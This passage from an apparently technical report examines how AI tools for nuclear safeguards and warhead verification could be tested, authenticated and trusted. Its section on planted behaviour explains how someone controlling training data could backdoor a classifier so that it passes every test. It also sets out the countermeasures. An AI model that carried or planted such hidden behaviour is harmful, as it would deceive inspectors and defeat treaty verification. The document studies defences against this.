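The public evidence is thinner for surveillance and spent fuel. In October 2021, an IAEA working group on AI named accuracy and false alarms as problems for both. AI sometimes did as well as traditional instruments at verifying spent fuel, but not well enough to make decisions on its own. For surveillance, the group wanted developers to penalise missed events more heavily than false alarms during training. It gave no detection rates. Five years later, the Joint Research Centre's figure of 98% fewer events to review is the most specific public result for a tool entering use, but it measures the reduction in workload, not how many events the tool misses.

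### Very small nuclear tests

Whether a violation is detected depends as much on its size as on the conditions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, bans all nuclear explosions. Nuclear-armed states generally interpret the ban as allowing plutonium experiments that don't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty's global sensor network can detect explosions above about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, but these experiments are far smaller and take place inside steel vessels underground.

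Inspectors might be able to measure the gamma rays that come through the vessel after the explosion. In *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 66 million spectra to find out whether a machine learning model could use such measurements to tell if the explosion had exceeded an agreed limit. They varied the size of the explosion, the thickness of the vessel, the mass of plutonium and the time since the test, and added random noise. The model used 82 ratios between peaks in the spectrum.

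With a limit of 10 kg of TNT, the model missed 2% of 13 kg explosions and gave false alarms for 13% of 9 kg explosions. Almost all of its errors were close to the limit. Reviewers should ask developers to report error rates at specific sizes like these, because an overall score doesn't distinguish between missing a violation just above a limit and missing one a hundred times larger. A developer could also raise an overall score by adding easy cases, so de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues measured performance only on explosions between a tenth of the limit and ten times the limit.

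They made ten noisy copies of each spectrum and kept all ten in either the training set or the test set. Splitting them between the two sets, a common mistake, could have let the model recognise a test spectrum from a near copy. For the same reason, a test of camera software should never include pictures of a cask loading that also appears in the training set.

The results still fall well short of a test for inspection use. All 66 million spectra come from the same physical model, so their number is little evidence that real vessels behave the same way, and the team doesn't expect much real data to become available. The trained model also did badly outside its training ranges, as the Los Alamos models had. The study excluded spectra in which the detector could not pick out the plutonium. In one part, this removed 25% of the spectra for the smallest mass of plutonium and 2.6% for the largest.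 An inspector would get no answer in those cases, and a state might arrange its tests to produce them. Reviewers should therefore report how often a tool gives no answer alongside its other results.

### Building the difficult cases

No archive contains many known violations, but the pond tool can still be tested because it detects casks, and a declared cask looks the same to a camera as an undeclared one. Every declared loading at a suitable pond can therefore serve as a test event. The records will not include cases where an operator tried to hide a cask, so someone has to create those cases.

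A test team could work through the IAEA glossary's list of ways a state might conceal a diversion, which includes replacing fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another site for the duration of an inspection, falsifying records and obstructing inspectors. The glossary also distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts over a longer period. A tool for a reprocessing plant needs test cases of both, since software that detects a sudden loss may miss a slow one.

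Which concealment methods matter depends on the tool. Borrowed fuel could fool an inspector who counts assemblies, but it doesn't matter for the pond tool because the fuel still has to arrive or leave in a cask. Interference with the cameras belongs in the tests of the equipment's security.

For the pond, an operator could help by moving an empty cask with half the lights off, or with the cask covered. People who didn't build the tool should plan these exercises, because developers tend to think of the problems they have already solved. The team should also stage innocent events that look suspicious, such as a large cleaning machine hanging from the crane, because a test with hard violations but only easy innocent scenes would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

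Staging events ties up the crane and the crew, but an IAEA manual on safeguards statistics suggests a way to save effort. It pairs large defects with an attributes test, which gives a yes or no answer, and medium-sized defects with a variables test, which measures an amount. Test designers can likewise sort violations by size and use most of the staged events to test the sizes at which the tool starts to fail.

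Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Developers can paste a cask into a picture of the empty hall or build a digital model of the hall and change the light. This is a good way to search thousands of combinations for ones the software handles badly. The test team should then stage some of those in the real hall, since the software may be reacting to a flaw in the artificial pictures. If the results from the real hall and the simulation disagree, the simulated ones shouldn't count towards approval.

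Whole sites should also stay out of the training data. If pictures from the same hall appear in both training and testing, the software may have learned what that hall looks like when empty, and would then do worse in a new one. The developers shouldn't see the final test pictures, and the inspectorate should replace the set after a few uses, because the developers learn something about its contents from each failed attempt.

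### Recognising unfamiliar data

No test can cover everything, so a tool should also warn its users when an input is unlike its training data. Ordinary classifiers often give no such warning. A model trained to sort pictures into "cask" and "no cask" will put a picture taken through a fogged lens into one of the two, sometimes with a high confidence score.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's uncertainty to noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the training range, a poorly chosen model, and chance in the training process. Several methods estimate this uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, the easiest method to understand, developers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points. If the copies agree about a picture, the answer is probably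 stable. If they disagree, the tool can send the picture to a person.

Copies trained on the same pictures can also make the same mistake, and then their agreement means little. Wu and colleagues report that in earlier work different methods produced different uncertainty ranges for the same nuclear data. Another method, conformal prediction, can guarantee that its ranges contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as those used to set up the method, and a state that is hiding something breaks that assumption.

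An inspectorate should therefore test a tool's "not reviewed" warnings as well as its alarms. At the pond, the test team could fog a lens, turn a camera slightly, or use pictures from a pond of another design, and count how often the software returns the warning. It should also count how often good pictures trigger the warning, because a tool that sent half the footage back to inspectors might avoid serious mistakes but would be of little use.

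### Target values and laboratory tests

Safeguards laboratories have long dealt with a similar problem. Since 1993, the IAEA and its partners have published International Target Values, which state how much measurement uncertainty is acceptable for each method and type of material. The values reflect what competent laboratories and inspectors achieve in routine work. They list random and systematic errors separately. Only the random errors partly cancel out over many measurements.

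A similar list for AI tools could give the detection rate and false-alarm rate that a good tool should reach for each task under stated conditions, such as detecting casks at indoor ponds in dim light. Separating random errors from systematic ones would be especially useful. If fifty ponds use the same model and it misses a certain type of cask, that is a systematic error at all fifty, and reviewing more footage with the same model won't reveal it.

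The comparison is limited because a laboratory can check its instruments against reference material whose composition other laboratories have measured. No such material exists for "a cask that someone is trying to hide", so the target values would depend on who designed the test cases. People hiding a cask can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, which is not a problem when measuring a certified sample of plutonium. No list of target values for AI tools is known to exist, and the first one would probably be more useful for comparing tools than for approving them.

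Proficiency tests may be easier to adapt. The laboratories that analyse samples for the IAEA have to qualify first and later receive control samples of known composition. The OPCW, which inspects chemical sites, sends laboratories samples containing chemicals that it doesn't name beforehand. To qualify to analyse real samples for the OPCW, a laboratory needs good marks in three consecutive tests, and it fails a test if it reports a relevant chemical that isn't there.

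An inspectorate could run the same kind of test on software. The developer would hand over a finished version, and the inspectorate would run it on pictures the developer had never seen, including many in which nothing happens. Failing a tool for a single false alarm would be too strict for the pond, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but reasonable for a warhead classifier. Requiring a tool to pass several rounds with new cases would make it harder to pass by luck.

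### A test for the pond tool

The figures below are one possible choice for the invented pond, with a target detection rate of 95% under each condition. If the tool meets that target and an inspector checking the random sample of 412 pictures finds 90% of the casks the tool misses, the two together would miss about 0.5% of undeclared casks. This assumes that the inspector recognises a cask when it appears in the sample, even under conditions that cause the software to miss it.

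| Part of the test | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loadings | 59 declared loadings at ponds of the same design, none of them used in training | No misses |
| Dim light | 59 loadings, a few staged and the rest artificial | No misses |
| Covered or unfamiliar casks | 59 loadings, a few staged and the rest artificial | No misses |
| Normal operation | 90 days of footage from each of several ponds, including refuelling | On average, no more than 26 falsely marked sequences per pond |
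| Unusable pictures | 59 periods with a fogged, blocked or moved camera | "Not reviewed" every time |

The limit of 26 is 0.1% of the 25,920 pictures. A tool would need a true detection rate of about 99.9% to have a good chance of passing the first three parts, even though passing demonstrates a rate of only 95%.

The artificial loadings are the weak point. If an operator agrees to stage ten loadings in dim light and the tool catches all ten, the real footage supports a detection rate of at least 74%. Adding the 49 artificial loadings raises that figure to 95% only if the artificial pictures are as difficult as real ones. The test report should give both figures. Until more staged events are available, the official who approves the tool could require inspectors to review all footage from periods when the lights were low.

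## Letting both sides trust the equipment, the software and the model

A good test result is of little use if someone can alter the tool afterwards. The pond classifier is fairly safe from this, because it runs on an IAEA computer with no network connection. The risk is much greater when one nuclear-armed state measures another's warheads, because the device is inside the host state's weapons complex and the host could gain by making it produce false results. The host also worries that the inspecting state's equipment might carry warhead design information out of the building.

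Authentication is the inspecting party's work to confirm that the equipment does what it should and that its results are genuine. Certification is the host's check that the equipment is safe and won't leak sensitive information. Either is fairly easy alone, but doing both is difficult because each party usually wants to be the last to handle the equipment, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*. Whoever goes last could undo the other's checks.

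The host seems to have the stronger claim, since it wants total confidence that nothing leaks, while the inspecting party asks only for "appropriate" confidence in the answer. MacArthur and colleagues reply that either party can veto the design and that the two will later swap roles, though the second point doesn't apply to the IAEA.

### From the measurement to a red or green light

An information barrier encloses every part of the device that handles secret data. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) describes one that Russia was to build for a store of weapons plutonium at Mayak that the United States would inspect.

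The host brings a closed canister to the device. One detector records the energies of its gamma rays, and another counts neutrons. Behind the barrier, software uses these measurements to work out whether the canister contains plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is typical of weapons, how much plutonium there is, and whether it is metal or oxide. The software compares each result with a limit the two states agreed on beforehand, and the inspectors see only lights for pass or fail.

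One approach checks attributes, which are agreed properties such as a minimum mass. The other checks whether an object matches a template, which is a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine. Matching is more specific, but someone has to keep the template secret. CIVET, an early American system, was meant to encrypt the template with two keys, one for each party, so that neither could read or change it alone.

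An inspector can learn a secret from yes-or-no answers by asking enough questions. Suppose a component contains between 2 and 10 kg of plutonium, and the inspector can change the mass limit between measurements. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow the mass to about 8 grams if the measurements were precise enough. The parties therefore have to fix the limits in advance. Tolk (2007) points out in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that measurement time can also leak information. If the device stops as soon as it has enough data, a short measurement reveals a strong source. Certification therefore has to cover timing, as well as radio signals and sound.

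The barrier hides everything except the indicator light, so a working device looks the same from the outside as a fake whose light is always green.

### The Los Alamos proposal

MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a six-step method for both parties to gain confidence in the same device.

1. *The parties develop the device together.* They agree on the design, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy. Neither may include a "black box", a part that the other doesn't fully understand.

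2. *The host certifies several copies.* It can examine them all in private, because it doesn't yet know which one the inspectors will use.

3. *The inspecting party selects copies at random.* It takes one for the inspection and at least one for its own laboratory. The parties store the rest under joint seal as spares.

4. *The inspecting party examines its laboratory copies at home.* It can take them apart and check whether they match the agreed design. It never returns them to service, so the host doesn't have to worry about what happened to them.

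5. *Both parties test the selected device on site.* The traditional test is to measure a radioactive source whose properties the designer of the device doesn't know.

6. *They use the device for the inspection.* From the moment of selection until then, both have to keep it under watch or seal.

If the host certifies ten copies and the inspecting party randomly selects one for the inspection and three for its laboratory, the host's best strategy is to tamper with two. The inspectors then have a 2 in 10 chance of using a tampered copy, and if they do, there is a 2 in 3 chance that all three laboratory copies are clean. The host therefore succeeds about 13% of the time, and the laboratory receives at least one tampered copy 53% of the time. If the laboratory takes only one copy, the host's best chance of success rises to 28%. These figures assume that the laboratory always detects tampering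 in the copies it receives.

Tolk warns that a device cannot be selected for outside examination after it has measured a secret object, because it might still contain traces of the measurement.

The fifth step is the weakest. A realistic test needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which belong to the host and must stay in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how inspectors could put a trusted test object into the device without the host knowing which one it was. Artificial electronic pulses could replace the object but would leave the detectors untested. MacArthur and colleagues also acknowledged that random selection can become slow and expensive, and that its practical details were poorly understood.

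### Checking the device as it develops

Inspecting a finished device is harder than inspecting it stage by stage. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, starts with a complete list of the functions the parties have agreed to allow. Anything not on the list is forbidden. The inspectors compare the circuit diagram with the allowed functions, then the list of electrical connections with the diagram, and then the board layout with the connections. Once they trust the result of one stage, they use it to check the next.

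Brotz distinguishes two kinds of comparison. An exact comparison tests whether two things are identical, such as whether the program in the device matches a trusted copy bit for bit. A functional comparison tests whether two different things do the same job, such as a program's source code and the machine code compiled from it. Exact comparisons leave little doubt, but someone first has to establish trust in the original by functional comparison. In many cases, the tools for functional comparison are still a research problem or don't exist.

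Checks also have to continue after the device is finished. In *Authentication Procedures*, Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) cover a device's design, construction, installation and use, and call for new checks after every repair or upgrade. They expect the cost to rise more and more steeply as the parties demand more confidence, and certainty to remain out of reach. They would therefore sometimes accept worse performance to get a simpler device, for example by using an older processor with fewer features.

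Buying ordinary parts anonymously also helps, because a supplier can't tamper with parts for a customer it doesn't know about. Tolk recommends buying compilers anonymously too. Tolk also recommends buying enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole treaty, ideally from one production batch.

All this work is necessary even though the device only shows a light. Geelhood and colleagues explain that if the inspecting party can't establish that the device is credible, it would save money by simply believing the host's declaration about the canister.

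### Hardware from one side, software from the other

Joint development is difficult if the parties distrust each other's engineers. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, propose dividing the equipment into modules, so that one party can supply a module that the other has reason to trust. They note that programmable parts make this harder.

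Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. They call the part that processes secret data the red side and the part that communicates with the user the black side. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspecting party supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each party also provides its own black side. The host therefore controls the electronics that could leak secret data, while the inspectors control the calculation that could give a false result.

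Even with this division, the host has to read the inspectors' program to make sure it doesn't hide secrets in the output, and the inspectors need to know that the host's hardware runs their program as written. But each side has less to check than if the other had built the whole device.

### Electronics simple enough to examine

Modern chips are a problem for both parties because inspection can't rule out a hidden function. A chip can contain millions of components far too small to show up on an X-ray. One response is to use computers from the 1980s, whose chips have fewer, larger parts. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) remove the computer altogether in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*.

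Their device fires pulses of neutrons through an object. Fast neutrons reach the detector first, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies, which leaves gaps at particular times. The full pattern would reveal too much about a warhead, so the circuit counts neutrons only during two short windows, which the parties would agree on in the treaty, and discards the signal at all other times. A row of small lights shows the total in binary.

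The circuit has about 500 resistors, capacitors, transistors and similar parts, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. Inspectors could X-ray each part or dismantle a sample of them. The counts could still reveal something, so the host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil changes the counts for the trusted object and the tested object in the same way, so inspectors can compare the two without learning how much uranium either contains.

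In a test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the team used plates of highly enriched uranium in place of a genuine warhead component and plates of depleted uranium as the fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates gave a different result. Metal plates are a much easier target than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could still substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping. They haven't worked out a certification procedure, and the detector, cables, power supply and neutron source would all need separate checks.

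### What earlier trials taught

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to verify material from dismantled weapons. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes information barriers as part of the initiative's technical work. These barriers matter even more with an international inspectorate, because its staff come from many countries and the nuclear powers have promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the project to build AVNG, a Russian-American device for measuring plutonium, partially demonstrated joint development.

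The United States and the United Kingdom had an easier task because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets, so no harm was done if an experimental barrier leaked. The US National Nuclear Security Administration describes their work from 2000 to 2015 in a report published jointly with the British. In a 2008 exercise, a physicist took the barrier's place, looking at the secret measurements and telling the inspectors only what they were allowed to know. In 2011 the two countries rehearsed dismantling a realistic mock-up containing real nuclear material. The exercise exposed the conflict between certification and authentication, and specialists who reviewed it in 2014 increasingly favoured joint development. By 2015 the two countries were building a radiation monitor together to put this into practice.

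The trials also showed that a device can be free of tampering and still give misleading results. One American system, TRADS, estimated the minimum mass of plutonium in an object, but its estimates depended heavily on assumptions about the object. In several measurement campaigns, no single technique could confirm every property the host had declared. A treaty will therefore probably need several devices, each with its own checks.

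### Vulnerability assessment and signed data at the IAEA

Americans and the IAEA use the same terms differently. Kouzes and colleagues explain that Americans use "authentication" for checking equipment, whereas the IAEA uses it for checking that data are valid and calls the equipment work "vulnerability assessment". In the American usage they describe, a vulnerability assessment is typically the host's search for leaks. Tolk wants every party to carry out a vulnerability assessment.

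Before its inspectors rely on a piece of equipment, the IAEA tries to find out how someone could tamper with it. To test a camera for a fuel pond, specialists would try to replace its pictures, change its clock and open its case without leaving a mark. The IAEA often leaves its equipment for months at a plant where the operator can reach it. It may also share equipment or data with the operator or another inspectorate, such as Euratom, and then it can't control every cable and computer the pictures pass through.

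Digital signatures solve much of this problem. The camera contains a secret key. When it takes a picture, it calculates a short fingerprint of the file and uses the key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make a new one. If someone changes a single pixel, the check fails, so the plant, Euratom and the IAEA can all use the same picture, no matter who delivered it.

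A signature doesn't show that the camera was pointing at the pond, or that nobody had put a photograph in front of the lens, so inspectors still need seals and still need to look at the scene itself. The signature also covers only the original file. If the pond tool shrinks or brightens pictures before the classifier processes them, the IAEA has to check the signature first, keep the original, and record the change. The tool should then sign its own marks and the version of the model that made them, so that nobody can later add or remove an alarm.

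Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to test a whole device at once in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. Before the equipment leaves their hands, inspectors measure a radioactive source under a long series of random settings, which they keep secret. When the equipment comes back, they repeat the series and compare the results. Radioactive decay is random, so the counts never match exactly. For each setting, the team therefore averages this quantity over the 1,024 channels of the detector:

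(first count − second count)² / (first count + second count)

If only chance separates the two measurements, the average is close to 1. With 100 counts in a channel, a 5% increase gives only 0.12, too little to notice. With 10,000 counts, the same increase gives about 12, so long measurements can reveal small changes. In the team's demonstration, the method detected both kinds of tampering they tried. Vavrek and colleagues were thinking mainly of arms control, but they think the method could also help with safeguards equipment that inspectors leave in locked cabinets. The method works only if the equipment was sound when the inspectors made the first series of measurements.

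### A warhead classifier that learns

The devices discussed so far follow rules a person wrote. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose a device that learns its rule from examples. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* gives enough detail to show what a review of such a device would involve.

Lyu and colleagues want to do without templates, arguing that an inspector can't be sure the template warhead is genuine, that it might leak secrets, and that it works only for warheads of the same design. In their scheme, a neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium-235, and the resulting neutrons pass through a plastic wall 10 cm thick. The wall has 400 holes, and the host fills 60% of them with plastic rods in a random pattern that the inspectors don't know. Behind the wall are 1,024 detectors that need no electronics because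 neutrons produce visible bubbles in them. The wall scrambles the readings, which would otherwise show the warhead's round shape.

A neural network, trained only on computer simulations, learns to sort the scrambled readings into genuine and fake. In one fake, the team reduced the share of uranium-235 from 96.3% to 49%, and in another they removed 4 of the 12 kg of weapon-grade uranium. In a real inspection, the host would declare its material, and the two parties would together run the simulations, train the network and seal it. The host would then build the wall, the inspectors would start the neutron source, and the network would classify the readings.

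The press presented this as more advanced than it is. The Star headlined its 2025 article *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, but the article says the project has completed only its first step. Lyu and colleagues give no error rate and report no test on real material, so reviewers don't yet have the evidence an accuracy test would require.

Another problem is that the network counts loose pieces of uranium as genuine if they have the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core, because the team wanted it to ignore design. A state could therefore hand over such pieces in place of a warhead. That would defeat the purpose of a treaty that counts warheads, though it wouldn't matter under one that limits weapon-grade uranium.

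The statistical argument for the scheme is weaker than it looks because it depends on each round being independent. Lyu and colleagues explain zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, with the story of a ring-shaped tunnel blocked by a locked door. Someone who claims to know the password goes in by either path, and a verifier then calls out which path to come back by. A cheat can't get through the door, so has a 1 in 2 chance of having entered by the path the verifier names. The chance of passing 16 independent rounds this way is 1 in 65,536. But a neural network tends to repeat its mistakes, so having it check the same fake 16 times could be little better than having it check once.

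The wall may not hide everything either. In the simulations, the fakes produced noticeably fewer neutrons than the genuine warheads, and the wall doesn't remove this difference because the host always fills the same share of the holes. An inspector who sees the readings might use the total neutron count to estimate how much uranium-235 the warhead contains. If the total is that informative, a simple limit on the count might also identify the fakes without a neural network. The paper doesn't report a comparison of the two methods.

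### What a learned model changes

Inspectors can learn a great deal about an ordinary device by reading its program. A neural network's program is short and mostly the same for every task, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A small network with 1,024 inputs, one layer of 64 units and a single output has 65,665 weights. They would fit on a very simple computer, but nobody could read them and say what the network will do with an unusual object. In Brotz's terms, the parties can still use exact comparison, but functional comparison mostly fails. They also have to control everything that produced the weights.

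| Part | Usual check | What a learned model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Experts read it and compare it with the agreed functions | The program says little about the behaviour |
| Training data | None, because there are no such data | Both parties have to approve the examples and keep a sealed copy |
| Training process | Experts check the compiler | Each party has to be able to repeat the training and get the same weights |
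| Weights | Inspectors compare fingerprints of files | A match proves identity and says nothing about quality |
| Hardware | Inspectors X-ray parts and select copies at random | Large networks need complex chips, which nobody can fully inspect |

Repeating the training is the most useful of these checks. If both parties start with the same examples, program and random numbers, they should get identical weights. If the weights match, neither party can have substituted a different model. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change the result, so the parties would also have to agree on the hardware. The check doesn't show that the examples were good.

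Even for ordinary software, the fingerprint of an analysis program also doesn't reveal changes to the other software it depends on, as Vavrek and colleagues point out. For a neural network, the fingerprint would have to cover the weights, the steps that prepare the data, the alarm limit, and any library that does the arithmetic. Geelhood and colleagues advise against large libraries and want little or no operating system, which rules out most of the software normally used for machine learning. They also forbid programs that modify themselves, which would exclude a network that keeps learning during inspections.

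The weights may also be secret. MacArthur and colleagues require that a device contain no classified information when it is switched off. A network trained on measurements of real warheads could break this rule permanently, since someone who studied its weights might recover details of the warheads. The host would then have to classify the weights and keep them from the inspectors, leaving the inspectors with the kind of black box the Los Alamos proposal forbids. Encrypting the weights with two keys, as CIVET was to do with templates, would stop either party from changing them without the other, but the inspectors still couldn't examine them.

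Training on invented designs avoids the secrecy problem. But if the designs are too unlike the host's real warheads, the network may fail on the real ones, and the inspectors can't check how similar they are without learning the secret. The Chinese proposal faces the same dilemma, because Lyu and colleagues have the inspecting party help run simulations based on the host's declaration. A more detailed declaration should improve the network, but it would also reveal more about the host's warheads.

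Dividing the work as Brotz and colleagues suggest wouldn't settle this. Inspectors who supply the program for the secret side would naturally supply the weights too, but they have no real warheads to train the model on. If the host supplies the weights instead, it controls the calculation the inspectors were supposed to control.

### Behaviour that someone planted

Engineers have long worried about hidden switches, which make a device work correctly in tests but give false results in use. Tolk says that performance tests will not find them. Geelhood and colleagues explain that a test would reveal the switch only if it happened to include the signal that activates it, and the host has no reason to provide that signal. Both were writing about conventional equipment, where experts can at least look for the switch in the program or the circuit.

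A learned model may contain nothing comparable to find. Someone with influence over the training data or process could teach a model to respond wrongly to some rare feature and correctly to everything else. The model could pass every accuracy test, because the testers would have no reason to include that feature, and a person reading the weights would see nothing out of place.

Most of the earlier protections don't help if the agreed model already has the planted behaviour. Random selection works because the laboratory can find a copy that differs from the agreed design, but in this case every copy matches. A matching fingerprint would confirm that the device contains the bad model. The random settings that Vavrek and colleagues use would give the same results before and after, since nothing has changed.

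The parties can still make it harder to plant behaviour in a network. Both can contribute training examples and inspect each other's, and each can train a separate network on data it controls. The device could then show green only if both networks classify the warhead as genuine. A host that planted behaviour in its own network would gain nothing unless the inspectors' network also accepted the fake. This would cause more false alarms, because either network could reject a genuine warhead. It would also protect only against false acceptances, so an inspecting party that wanted to accuse an honest host could plant behaviour that makes its own network reject genuine warheads.

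The same risk applies to the pond tool if an outside company trains it, even though the IAEA controls the computer. The inspectors' random sample of unmarked pictures protects against it because the sample doesn't depend on the model, but inspectors can't take such a sample behind an information barrier.

### Doing without a learned model

Other methods avoid the information barrier and the neural network by never recording the secret in the first place. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed the first. Suppose a trusted warhead would add g bubbles to a particular detector, where g is secret. Before the inspection, the host loads that detector with N − g bubbles, where N is a number both parties know. A tested warhead then adds x bubbles, and the inspectors read

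N − g + x

If the warhead matches the trusted one, x equals g apart from random variation, and every detector shows about N. The inspectors learn only that the two objects match. If the objects don't match, the readings can reveal something about the difference, so an honest host has good reason to position the object carefully.

A dishonest host might load the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host could prepare two sets that are supposed to be identical, and the inspectors could choose at random which one to use on the trusted warhead and use the other on the warhead being tested. A set prepared for a fake would give the wrong answer on the trusted warhead, so the host would have a 1 in 2 chance of being caught each time. The tunnel story relies on the same kind of independent choice, which is missing when a neural network judges the result. *A physical zero-knowledge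 object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experimental demonstration of key parts of the method.

Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that the inspectors are not allowed to touch the loaded detectors, and so have to trust the host with much of the measurement. His alternative, CONFIDANTE, lets inspectors watch the measurement in real time. Sandia's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) describes a single detector inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of openings. The two objects being compared stand on opposite sides of the cylinder. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so wherever one half lets radiation through, the opposite half blocks it. If the objects are identical, the changes in radiation from each cancel out and the detector counts at a steady rate.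 If they differ, the rate rises and falls as the cylinder turns.

The team tried it at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two identical half-spheres of plutonium dioxide, and the rate stayed steady. Two different objects didn't cancel out. The main danger is poor alignment, which could reveal the outline of a warhead. Marleau suggests reducing the data to a single number that shows whether the rate is steady, because nobody could work out the design from it. But this adds a processing step that both parties would also have to trust.

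According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), these methods often need special hardware and allow only a limited number of one-time measurements. They also need a genuine warhead for comparison. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that every measurement against a template depends on the template being authentic. If the template comes from a fake warhead, the method will approve every copy of that fake.

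Lyu and colleagues are right that this is a serious weakness, but inspectors can reduce it by taking the trusted object from a deployed weapon they choose at random, as Kowitt and colleagues suggest. To cheat, a state would then have to put fakes on many of its own missiles, which would weaken its deterrent. The parties would have to repeat the selection for each type of warhead, which is slow, but the method is easy to understand. Nobody has proposed an equally simple way to show that a set of simulated warheads is realistic and free of planted examples.

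For now, two states that want to verify warheads would do better with a fixed limit or a direct comparison than with a neural network. A network might be worth using if a treaty covered many designs and the host refused to provide a trusted example of each. It would then have to outperform a simple neutron count on real material, and the parties would still need another way to confirm that they were dismantling a warhead and not a box of uranium.

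## Testing inspectors and the tool together

The pond tool only marks pictures, and an inspector decides what the marks mean. The IAEA's 2025 workshop concluded that AI outputs still need human validation. Participants in Murphy and Barr's workshop thought strong human oversight was already standard practice at the agency, but they didn't measure how often inspectors catch a machine's mistakes. Requiring a human to decide settles who is responsible, but only a test can show whether that person will notice when the tool is wrong. In October 2021 an IAEA working group listed "how best to merge AI outputs with human perception and experience" among the subjects still to study.

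An inspector may accept a wrong output, such as a cleaning machine marked as a cask, or may miss an undeclared cask by never looking at the footage the tool left unmarked. A test has to measure these two errors separately, because an inspector can correct a wrong mark by looking carefully at a few pictures but must search through thousands to find a cask the tool missed.

### What the pond inspector and the tool catch together

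Suppose the tool flags 95% of cask movements, and the inspector recognises 90% of those it flags. If nobody reviews anything else, together they catch

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

Out of 1,000 movements, the tool would leave 50 unflagged, and the inspector would wrongly dismiss another 95. About two thirds of the failures would therefore happen after the tool had correctly flagged the movement. Improving the tool's rate to 99% would raise the joint rate only to 89.1%.

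Reviewing some of the unflagged footage adds to this. If s is the chance that the reviewed part includes a given missed cask, and the inspector again recognises 90% of what is there, the joint rate becomes

0.855 + 0.05 × s × 0.90

| Review of unflagged footage | s | Joint detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.5% |
| Nine whole days out of 90, chosen at random | about 10% | about 86% |
| 412 single pictures, chosen at random | 90% | 89.6% |
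| Everything | 100% | 90% |

The sample of 412 pictures is the size calculated earlier for a 12-hour loading. It is less than 2% of the footage, but reviewing it helps far more than reviewing nine whole days, because a sample spread over the whole period will probably include at least one picture of the cask. If the loading takes two hours, s drops to about 32% and the joint rate to 86.9%.

Reviewing unflagged footage cannot raise the joint rate above 90%, because the inspector still dismisses one flagged cask in ten. A second inspector who looked at every flagged sequence without knowing the first one's answer would help more. If their mistakes were independent, between them they would recognise 99% of the flagged casks, and the joint rate would be 94% even without a review of unflagged footage. But both may miss a cask under a tarpaulin, so the actual gain would be smaller.

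All of this depends on the 90% figure, which is invented. Experiments suggest that people do much worse than that on targets the software has missed.

### Sandia's experiments with faulty suggestions

The research closest to safeguards comes from Sandia National Laboratories. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) recruited people online and showed them 120 cloudy grey pictures, each with ten letter-like shapes. Participants had to say whether any shape was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. Without help, 37 participants found about 74% of the Ts.

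Another 208 participants did the same task with blue boxes around the supposed Ts. The researchers told them the boxes came from a machine learning program and might not always be right. In fact, the researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them control how often and in what way the "program" failed.

| Share of pictures the program got right | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy on all pictures | 91% | 93% | 96% |
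| Accuracy when the program boxed a wrong shape and there was no T | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the program missed a T | 66% | 67% | 52% |

Participants did better overall as the program improved, but they found fewer of the Ts it missed than people working without it. The choice of participants is unlikely to explain the difference, because both groups needed a good record on the recruiting site and the group using the program also needed the site's "master" qualification for consistently good work.

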